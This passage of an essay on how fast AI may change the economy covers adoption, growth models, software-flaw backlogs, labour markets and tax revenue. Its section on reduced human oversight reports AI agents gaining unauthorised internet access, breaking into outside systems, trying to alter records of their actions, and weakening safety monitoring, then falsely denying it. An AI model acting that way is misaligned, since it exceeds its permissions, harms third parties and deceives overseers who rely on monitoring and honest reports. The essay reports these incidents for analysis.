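The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and remained under human control. They argue that faster invention of AI methods does little to speed up the later stages, when developers turn those methods into useful products and people and institutions adopt the products and reorganise around them.

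The history of electricity shows why AI could advance quickly without transforming the economy at once. Factory owners gained little when they simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the whole factory around the new source of power and retrained their workers. Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Developers also need experience from real use to make a product reliable, and the need for safety limits how fast they can collect it, as the makers of self-driving cars found.

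Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can greatly outperform people at every task. Much of what happens in politics depends on chance, for instance, so even a perfect forecaster might only slightly beat a good human team. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute this, because mathematics has no such element of chance. Their argument about adoption is compatible with continued AI progress, so better test scores alone cannot refute it either.

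They later clarified in a September 2025 guide that a normal technology can still have large and unpredictable effects. Two months after that, they wrote an essay with several *AI 2027* authors. Both sides agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet and would probably soon master most existing benchmarks. They also agreed that "strong AGI", roughly AI that could take over human work in general, would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI was likely to exist.

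The comparison with electricity is imperfect because AI may speed up its own adoption. An electric motor could not help redesign the factory, but AI agents can write the software that connects them to a firm's systems and help train its staff. More than a billion people already use AI, partly because they had phones and internet connections before it arrived.

### Adoption and its effects in 2026

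Estimates of AI adoption vary with what a survey counts. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. The Census figure for all businesses is lower than Gallup's 53% partly because it counts a corner shop and a large bank equally.

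Effects on firms are harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Cunningham and colleagues report that nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These were their own estimates, and executives may not notice a small gain among everything else that affects their firm's results.

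Scientists use AI much more, but testing hypotheses remains a weak link in their work because AI has helped less with experiments than with generating ideas. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk.

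National productivity figures are ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reports Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade, which he took as a sign that AI was starting to pay off. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, gives an estimate of about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. It also cites the economist Jason Furman's estimate that data centers and related investment accounted for about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Such investment raises GDP whether or not AI raises productivity.

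CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* adds that a real boom should raise total output as well as output per hour. From 1995 to 2000, US output grew by about 5% a year, above its usual 3%. The recent productivity gains look more like those of 2009, when firms cut labor faster than output fell. One year of revised and disputed figures is not enough to show whether AI caused the recent gains.

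### How output itself could accelerate

The weak-link argument assumes that some tasks stay as slow as before. In the 100-hour example, AI could also shorten the last 20 hours. If it halved them by guiding electricians through each job, the limit would rise from fivefold to tenfold. If robots then took over the work entirely, that limit would disappear.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes how AI could expand physical production in stages. At first, AI gives human workers expert instructions, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Later, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, and their number could double about once a year. At that rate, a million robots would become a billion in ten years, so robots could take a decade to match the size of the human workforce. Better robots could shorten the doubling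 time, while a shortage of one essential part could lengthen it.

Full automation would matter so much because people cannot invest in more workers as they invest in more machines. Today, if firms keep adding machines without adding workers, each machine contributes less. In a fully automated economy, output rises in proportion to capital, and capital grows as follows:

growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

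With Jones and Tonetti's figures for investment (20%), output per unit of capital (0.4) and depreciation (5%), the economy grows by 3% a year. If better technology doubles output per unit of capital, growth rises to 11% a year, and a second doubling raises it to 27%. Research by AI would supply the better technology, and Tadepalli compares the way more efficient software increases the number of AI researchers to population growth.

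*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the same point about computing hardware, which firms can keep increasing per person, unlike human brains. It rules out infinite output but leaves open a strong acceleration. Growth might also become explosive under weaker conditions than Nordhaus assumed. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, models machines that become more productive as the economy collects data. More data or more machines alone would bring only limited growth, but both together can produce runaway growth, even if tasks are weak links at first and extra data has steeply diminishing value.

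In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed 12 arguments for and against explosive economic growth from AI. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they gave even odds that AI would make the economy grow roughly ten times as fast as now by the end of the century, with great uncertainty. Many economic models support this forecast, but only if machines can replace labor throughout the economy. Even then, land, natural resources, electricity supply and laws could all limit growth.

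### What would separate the two views

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise attributes most of the gap between the two groups to weak links. Faster progress on benchmarks will therefore not settle the argument. Weak growth in 2026 will not settle it either, because both sides could have expected that while people still did most of the work.

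GDP may not settle it for a long time either. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task. More specific observations would be more useful:

| What to watch | If weak links persist | If AI is removing them | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that computers cannot easily check | AI stays unreliable | Quality rises soon after it does in mathematics and coding | No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees |
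| Firms that use AI heavily | Gains level off as other tasks hold them back | Each new model brings further gains | Most executives report no effect yet |
| Scientists' untested hypotheses | The backlog keeps growing | Automated laboratories reduce it | More backlogs growing than shrinking |
| Labor productivity | Growth stays near its past range | Growth keeps rising for years | No clear break |
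| Machines' share of the cost of making electronics | Stays flat | Approaches 100% | Flat or falling slightly |

The last row could give the earliest warning of robots building robots. The Stanford lab traces each dollar spent on electronics through the whole supply chain and calculates the share that ends up paying for capital instead of labor. A share of 100% would mean the industry could reproduce itself without workers. The industries that make machines would probably approach that point long before robots were numerous enough to change GDP.

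## Why speed itself can destabilise a society

AI could strain a society well before it has much effect on economic growth. Instability here means change that outruns a society's ability to notice problems, correct them and adapt its laws and habits. This differs from harm that would occur at any speed. A weapon that can kill millions, for example, is dangerous whether it takes five years or fifty to develop.

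Speed is destabilising when problems accelerate and the response to them does not. Suppose a new product has a hidden defect, and regulators take a year to find it and ban the product. The product starts with 10,000 users. If use doubles once a year, 20,000 people have the product when the ban comes. If use grows ten times as fast, it doubles ten times in that year, and about 10 million people have it. The harm is then 500 times as great, even though the defect and the regulators' speed are the same. If the regulators also worked ten times as fast, the ban would again come at 20,000 users.

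### What Vinge and Solomonoff expected

Vinge expected people to see signs of the singularity in advance. Machines would take over more and more skilled work, and new ideas would spread faster. When he began writing, radical ideas seemed to take decades to enter the general culture. By 1993 they seemed to take about 18 months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination. He thought the singularity would become a commonplace topic and still come as a surprise. Perhaps even the researchers who caused it would be surprised, because they would believe they were only adjusting a few settings.

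The prediction that a rapid transition would take people by surprise matters most for stability, because people cannot respond to a change they have not noticed. Events in 2026 give this prediction some support, since the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic was much larger than the AI Futures Project had expected. But METR detected the speed-up, and the forecasters revised their dates within weeks.

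Solomonoff considered what would happen once AI had made the scientific community a hundred times as large. The previous century had produced relativity, cars, aircraft, nuclear power, fusion bombs, lasers and computers, each of which might take a person years to understand. He asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year, and called the result "future shock".

A century of inventions would probably take more than a year, because a hundred times as many researchers would not make progress a hundred times as fast. With λ at 0.6, a value economists often use, they would make progress about 16 times as fast, so those inventions would take about six years, or longer if ideas became harder to find.

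Solomonoff thought that new technologies had usually spread slowly enough for people to adjust. But his main example, nuclear energy, shows that people can manage a technology badly even when they have time. Governments had decades to think about it, and in his view they still spent enormous sums on weapons and power stations for little benefit.

### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a similar compression in more detail. They imagine everything that people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025 happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, astronauts walk on the moon in 1929, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The United States starts its atomic bomb project in October 1926 and drops a bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which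 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add a second version, in which technology changes as much as it did over the century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This version is closer to what AI might do, because AI would speed up research while people would still need time to think, talk and learn.

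AI would also speed up some parts of public decision-making more than others. Officials could use it to analyse a policy in minutes, but the next election would still take place on its usual date. The table shows how much technological change would occur during four typical delays if progress were ten times as fast as usual. The durations are illustrative.

| Process | What AI could speed up | What would still take time | Change during the process |
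|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year term of office | Policy analysis and drafting | Waiting for the next election | 40 years' worth |
| Three-year court case | Legal research | Hearings, deliberation and appeals | 30 years' worth |
| Five-year treaty negotiation | Drafting and finding possible deals | Building trust and winning approval at home | 50 years' worth |
| Ten-year study of a product's health effects | Analysing the data | Waiting for the effects to appear | 100 years' worth |

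Learning from accidents may be especially hard to speed up. Regulators often write safety rules after something has gone wrong, and some harms take years to appear. By the time regulators understand the harm from one version of a technology, people might be using a very different one.

In an emergency, a judge can issue an order within hours and a parliament can pass a law in a day. But they usually act this fast by leaving out consultation, evidence or appeals, which makes mistakes more likely and leaves less opportunity to find them.

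MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if AI development continues without a deliberate slowdown. In their simple model, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers. They accept that the need for experiments and equipment would slow progress, but expect the extra effort to outweigh this.

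### Where the comparison breaks down

The details of the compressed century are not predictions. Faster invention does not by itself shorten a crisis. Kennedy's deadline depended largely on how soon Soviet ships could reach Cuba and how soon the missiles there would be ready to fire. New technology could shorten a crisis by speeding up weapons or communications, but there is no reason to expect exactly a tenfold change. Wars and new constitutions also have causes other than technology, so they would not necessarily happen ten times as often.

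Governments can also deal with several technologies at once. If ten times as many new products need regulation, they can hire more regulators rather than give each product a tenth of the attention. This works less well for decisions that only a head of government, a legislature or a supreme court can make.

A more serious objection is that most inventions affect society only when people use them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, a century of inventions could appear within ten years and still reach ordinary life gradually. But a single user can do great damage with some technologies. One criminal with a new hacking tool can attack a thousand companies that have not adopted it, and each then has to protect itself.

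### When attack and defence move at different speeds

Chan and colleagues use viruses and vaccines to explain this mismatch. AI could speed up the design of both. But a virus copies itself and spreads from person to person, whereas people have to manufacture, deliver and administer every dose of a vaccine.

Suppose designing a vaccine takes 30 days, and making and distributing it takes another 200. If AI cuts the design time to one day, the vaccine reaches people after 201 days instead of 230, only 13% sooner. Those 29 days matter, since an outbreak that doubles every week grows nearly 18-fold in that time. But the remaining 201 days are mostly physical work that better designs do little to shorten.

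The order in which abilities arrive matters too. The danger is greater if AI models can help people misuse biology before developers have good safeguards against it. Some defences work against many diseases, so governments can prepare them in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, disinfecting indoor air with ultraviolet light and building systems to detect new pathogens.

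In software, people can copy both an attack and a repair in seconds. Chan and colleagues therefore think defenders could keep pace with attackers, although slow procedures inside organisations might still hold defenders back.

### Software flaws in 2026

Reports of software flaws have increased much faster than security experts expected. In 2025, the public catalogue of known flaws gained 48,244 entries, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). In June 2026, FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast about 66,000 new entries for the year. The 2026 total had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026).

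The number of catalogued software flaws is rising mainly because AI tools search for them on their own, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). It is also rising because there is more software to examine and organisations have been adding old flaws to the catalogue.

Attackers have used few of these flaws. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, by the security firm VulnCheck, counts 495 that attackers exploited for the first time in the first half of 2026. That is equivalent to 1.4% of the flaws published in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the share was still near 1.4% in mid-November. Attackers are no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 such flaws that VulnCheck could identify, or 1.3%.

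The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell because discovery grew faster than exploitation. The Next Web reports that the number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of exploited flaws rose by 10%. More reassuringly, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025, according to VulnCheck.

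Google's figures are more worrying. Its researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). The monthly rate was therefore about two-thirds higher. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study published fixes and then attack people who have not installed them. VulnCheck and Google count different sets of flaws, so it is unclear whether exploitation is speeding up.

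To defend against a newly found software flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real, write a repair and check that the repair breaks nothing else. Users then have to install it. FIRST considers people the bottleneck, and says that a drop in published flaws often just means that staff are ill or on holiday. It expects the work of maintaining software to roughly double, but the work of installing urgent repairs to stay about the same, because few flaws need immediate action.

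Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful AI model to find flaws in their software, shows the backlog. By July, the project had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had become entries in the public catalogue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. In November, the same magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* cited VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix.

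The true share is probably higher, because the ledger seems to leave out some repairs. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser with help from the same project, more than the ledger's total. Mozilla already had a system for testing large numbers of possible flaws, which many small volunteer projects lack.

Defenders can get faster and still fall behind if attackers speed up more. The security company Synack found that its customers took an average of 38 days to fix a flaw in 2025, down from 63 in 2024. If attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw and now need one, the period in which they can attack would have grown from 33 days to 37.

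Rushed repairs can also cause the kind of disruption they are meant to prevent, because every repair changes a working system. A single case from November 2026 illustrates this risk. The US National Security Agency suffered an outage that the director of national intelligence attributed to urgent patching of flaws found by AI. Other large organisations also had outages that week, but the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that officials and companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

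### Less human oversight of AI research

Automating research can make problems harder to notice. People who do less of the work have fewer chances to see that something is wrong, and may gradually lose the skill to recognise it. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research and development work done by AI with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

The volume of work adds to the difficulty. If Anthropic's engineers spend as much time on review as before, the eightfold rise in their code means each line gets an eighth of the attention. AI can do some of the checking, but Chan and colleagues say that nobody has found a reliable way to use it for this, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

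Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could corrupt the development of its successors. If a company trains a new model every three months and takes six months to discover the misalignment, the system may already have helped build two more models.

Several incidents in 2026 show that AI agents can act outside the limits people set:

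- *OpenAI and Hugging Face.* OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents security tests to complete separately. The agents worked together, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done.
- *OpenAI's monitoring.* In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that the company had no satisfying explanation.
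- *Anthropic's security tests.* Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly ignored signs that the systems were real, but had not tried to hide their actions.

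Speed matters because it affects how much agents do before people understand what went wrong. It did not necessarily cause any of this behavior, and agents could misbehave during slow development too. The response to the Hugging Face incident was fairly quick. OpenAI published an account in July, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research followed with an independent investigation in August. But outside researchers can investigate only the incidents that somebody detects and discloses.

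### How late governments find out

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

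A delay of about three months would matter less if AI changed slowly. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete would have risen by about 60% before the government knew there was a problem. Any new law would come later still. Better detection and a duty to report incidents promptly could have removed the three-month delay, but faster analysis by officials would not have, because they had nothing to analyse.

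Governments can also fail to see the importance of information they already have. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun. They suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. That share is hard to measure. AI already writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, but people still direct most of the research, so observers could reasonably disagree about whether the company has passed the halfway point.

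### Reasons to expect a more stable transition

AI's abilities are likely to arrive unevenly, so society may have more time than it would if everything sped up at once. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, since scientists would still need to run experiments and manufacturers would need specialised materials. Cunningham and colleagues add that politics and regulation could greatly slow the use of AI.

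Uneven progress in AI could delay some dangers but bring others before defences are ready. AI improves fastest where computers can check the results, as they can in hacking. Many defences, including vaccines, depend on slower physical work.

Better AI can also give defenders an advantage if they act on what it finds. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently with equally good AI.

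| Share of flaws each side can find | Share of their findings that defenders fix | Flaws left for attackers to use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | All | 25 |
| 90% | All | 9 |
| 90% | One in ten | About 82 |

Better AI on both sides reduces the danger if defenders fix everything they find, but more than triples it if they fix only a tenth. The example is too favourable to defenders because it assumes that they finish before attackers begin, and it ignores new flaws that AI may introduce when it writes code. Still, it shows why the backlog of repairs matters more than the number of discoveries. Help Net Security's account of the FIRST forecast suggests that maintainers could use faster discovery to eliminate whole categories of flaw, which would reduce their later workload.

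AI might also help governments understand and respond to change. Solomonoff hoped that intelligent machines would explain new technologies in terms people could follow, and thought people would be foolish to use any technology that nobody could explain to them. He also expected machines to predict the effects of policies much better than people can. But he recognised that a public prediction can change the outcome. For example, if a government predicts a food shortage, people may rush to the shops and cause one. Officials can also get the answer they want by choosing which data to provide.

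Some evidence suggests that AI can improve public reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. They also expect AI to help rival governments find agreements that both would accept. They do not argue that rapid progress would be worse overall, since it could bring new medicines and much greater wealth sooner.

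These benefits depend on whether the people in charge use AI and listen to it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, British and American officials doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models. Political leaders also tend to choose advisers partly for their loyalty, and may prefer an AI that agrees with them. Governments can change their secrecy and purchasing rules and train staff to use AI, but this takes time, so they would need to start before a rapid transition begins.

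## Jobs, incomes and financial markets

When AI takes over people's work, they need time to find other work, and a rapid transition gives them less time. Whether they end up richer or poorer also depends on how much work is left for them and who receives the income from AI.

### When automation raises wages

Automation can raise or lower employment. It replaces workers in some tasks but also makes workers more productive, which can lead firms to hire more of them, according to DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper. For example, AI might double the output of each translator at an agency that employs 100. The agency would then need 125 translators if lower prices led customers to order two and a half times as much translation, but only 75 if orders rose by half.

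Automation can also create new kinds of work. DG Trésor notes that in earlier technological revolutions, new jobs made up for the ones that disappeared. But new jobs often combine old tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give the example of writing prompts for AI, which involves deciding what you want, drafting a request and judging the answer. People did all three before AI chatbots existed. A new job protects workers only if it includes something that machines cannot do as cheaply.

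In the most extreme case, machines do every task more cheaply than people. There could still be work for everyone, because there might not be enough machines to do it all, but wages would be low. If a machine can do what a person does in an hour for $2, employers have no reason to pay a person more than $2 an hour for that work, unless customers prefer a human.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

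Korinek and Suh model the path to this limit. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. As AI improves, machines can do harder tasks. Every task is a weak link, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and the tasks that only people can do hold back everything else, so they pay well. As fewer of these tasks remain, more people crowd into each one. Eventually labor is no longer scarce, and people earn only what a machine would earn for the same work. This happens when

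share of tasks automated = capital / (capital + labor)

Capital here means machines, computers and buildings, and the formula measures capital and labor by how much work each can do. If capital and labor can do equal amounts of work, labor loses its scarcity when machines can do half of all tasks. If capital can do ten times as much as labor, this happens when machines can do 91% of tasks. The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to the second case and assumes that tasks are very poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of 0.2).

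| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wages | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise nearly sevenfold, then fall by 85% while output grows by another third. Workers' pay could therefore rise for a long time until just before a collapse, and they couldn't predict the collapse from their wages.

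The table holds the amount of capital fixed. In practice, automation makes investment more profitable, and new capital makes labor scarce again, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, capital can grow by up to 18% a year in the long run. If difficult tasks never run out, wages grow by 2% a year when AI takes over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, by 18% when it takes over 9%, and by 6% when it takes over 15%. If AI takes over more than 18% a year, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse, even though some tasks always remain for people.

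Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, two of which end in AGI, here meaning AI that can do every task people can.

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Fall by 1% a year | Rise steadily | Grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | Growth settles at 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Takes off sooner |
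| Bout of automation | Fall rapidly, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | Grows in line with wages after the recovery |

With the chosen starting values, wages after the collapse are about 64% lower than at the beginning. In the two AGI scenarios, they stay at that level however much the economy grows.

Wages would collapse permanently only under strong assumptions. Machines must eventually do everything people can do, at a cost that leaves people no advantage. Investors must be able to keep adding machines, and society must let machines do every job they can. The general level of technology must also stay fixed, so that automation is the only kind of progress.

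The assumption of fixed technology is unrealistic for superhuman AI, because such AI would speed up research. When Korinek and Suh let AI automate research too, technology improves quickly enough to raise wages again after the collapse, although labor's share of income keeps falling. Society might also reserve some jobs for people, such as judging and priesthood, and enough such jobs would keep labor scarce. A limited supply of minerals or land would instead hold wages down. If such resources receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Korinek and Suh expect both faster research and scarce resources to matter, but do not model them together.

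Everyone in the model moves instantly to the best available task, so nobody is unemployed. Real workers need months or years to change occupation, so a fast transition does more harm than in the simulations.

### Thirty years or three

Suppose 160 million people have jobs, roughly as many as in the United States, and AI eventually takes over 30% of those jobs, or 48 million. If careers last 40 years, about 1.2 million of these workers retire each year, and employers can leave their posts empty without dismissing anyone.

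| | 30-year transition | 3-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost each year | 1.6 million | 16 million |
| Retirements from these jobs each year | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Workers who must change occupation each year | 0.4 million | 14.8 million |
| Still waiting at the end, if 2 million a year can move | None | 38 million |

The fast transition eliminates jobs at ten times the rate of the slow one, but it forces 37 times as many people to change occupation each year, because retirements cover three-quarters of the job losses in the slow transition and only a small share in the fast one. If two million people changed occupation each year, the backlog of displaced workers would take more than a decade to clear. These numbers are illustrative and assume that enough other jobs exist. Even the slow transition would affect young people, who would otherwise have taken the retirees' jobs.

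### The China Shock

The best historical test is the China Shock, the surge of Chinese imports into the United States that accelerated after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016) that it caused the loss of 2 million to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is at most about 200,000 a year, in an economy where employers hire millions of people every month.

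The labor market did not absorb these losses as easily as the arithmetic above suggests it should have. In *The China Shock* (2016), Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that wages and workforce participation stayed low in the hardest-hit areas for at least a decade. In later work they still found damage in 2019, although the growth in import competition had levelled off around 2010. The lost factories were concentrated in particular towns, relatively few people moved away, and local businesses lost customers too. National totals can therefore make adjustment look much easier than it is.

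Job losses from AI would probably be spread over more places than those from the decline of a single industry, such as furniture making, so individual towns might be spared the worst. But a former furniture maker could look for work in services, whereas AI affects tasks in most industries at once and leaves fewer safe occupations to move into. AI also threatens better-paid workers. The Journal's *AI is ‘likely’ behind some slowdown in youth employment in Ireland* reports that the research institute ESRI estimated that AI could displace 7% of Irish jobs in the short to medium term, and that middle- and higher-income households could be particularly exposed.

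These households usually have more savings and education, which should help them adjust. However, retraining works only if the new occupation lasts. Someone who spends two years qualifying for a job that AI takes over in the third year loses the time and the fees.

### What employment data showed in 2026

The strongest evidence that AI may already be affecting jobs comes from US payroll records covering 3.5 million to 5 million employees a month. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks it can do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. This left their employment in the more exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had grown at the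 same rate as in the others. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers.

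Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. Some of the differences also began before ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026) considered the AI explanation of an earlier version of the results flawed. In favor of the AI explanation, the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the analysis leaves out technology firms. The effect of the education adjustment is hard to interpret because AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn in formal education.

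*Generative AI*, a French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found a similar pattern in hiring, using administrative records of hires and departures. Permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. The difference was 20.8 percentage points for this age group but only 3.8 points for people over 50. Hires of all kinds fell by 22.1% in exposed occupations, so firms had not simply switched to temporary contracts.

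Hiring of young workers fell by 28%, but their departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23%, so the number employed need not have fallen by nearly as much as hiring. A firm with 100 young employees that used to hire 20 and lose 20 a year would now hire about 14 and lose about 15. Its young workforce would shrink by only one person a year, but someone looking for a first job would find far fewer openings. The study also surveyed about 6,000 firms, of which about 600 used AI intensively. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that total employment at these 600 had not fallen significantly relative to the others. The survey measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap appeared, so it is hard to tell whether AI caused the gap.

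By contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence in labor force surveys through August 2026 that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, and only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but this may be because firms hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

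Bank of Canada researchers found more cause for concern in job-finding rates. The gap in these rates between workers with the lowest and highest exposure to AI grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, according to The Logic, while the two groups lost or left jobs at nearly the same rate. Both Canadian results could be right if more people are competing for a similar number of openings. In the United States, Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis* reports that a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study attributed a 2.9-point rise in youth unemployment to a shortage of openings and 1.1 points to employers' shift towards AI-related roles and specialised skills.

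None of these studies tests a rapid transition, because they cover years in which AI mostly assisted people and many firms hardly used it. Firms in those years could also adjust by hiring fewer people, which would not be enough if AI took over millions of existing jobs within three years.

Comparing employment in jobs exposed to AI with employment in other jobs can misstate the total loss. If AI reduced employment equally in both groups, the comparison would show no loss. If people who could not find exposed jobs took other jobs instead, it would exaggerate the loss. These comparisons work best while AI affects only a few occupations, and would become less informative as its effects spread through the economy.

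### From wages to profits

If machines do more of the work, more income goes to the people who own them. Ownership is very unequal. The richest 10% of US households hold nearly 90% of the value of the shares and mutual funds that households own, according to Federal Reserve data. Many other people own shares through pension funds, but few could live on the income from them.

This shift also affects governments, because they depend heavily on taxing work. In the US fiscal year 2024, individual income taxes provided about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third, while corporate taxes provided about a tenth. The table shows what could happen in an economy that taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%.

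| | Output | Wages | Income from capital | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| Displacement with little growth | 105 | 42 | 63 | 22 |
| Displacement with strong growth | 200 | 40 | 160 | 36 |

With little growth, revenue falls by 8% while more people need unemployment benefits, retraining and medical help. With strong growth, revenue rises by half even though workers lose a third of their wages. Public finances are therefore most at risk from AI that can replace many workers without making the economy much richer. A rapid transition could include such a period, since the weak links described earlier may hold back output after jobs have begun to disappear.

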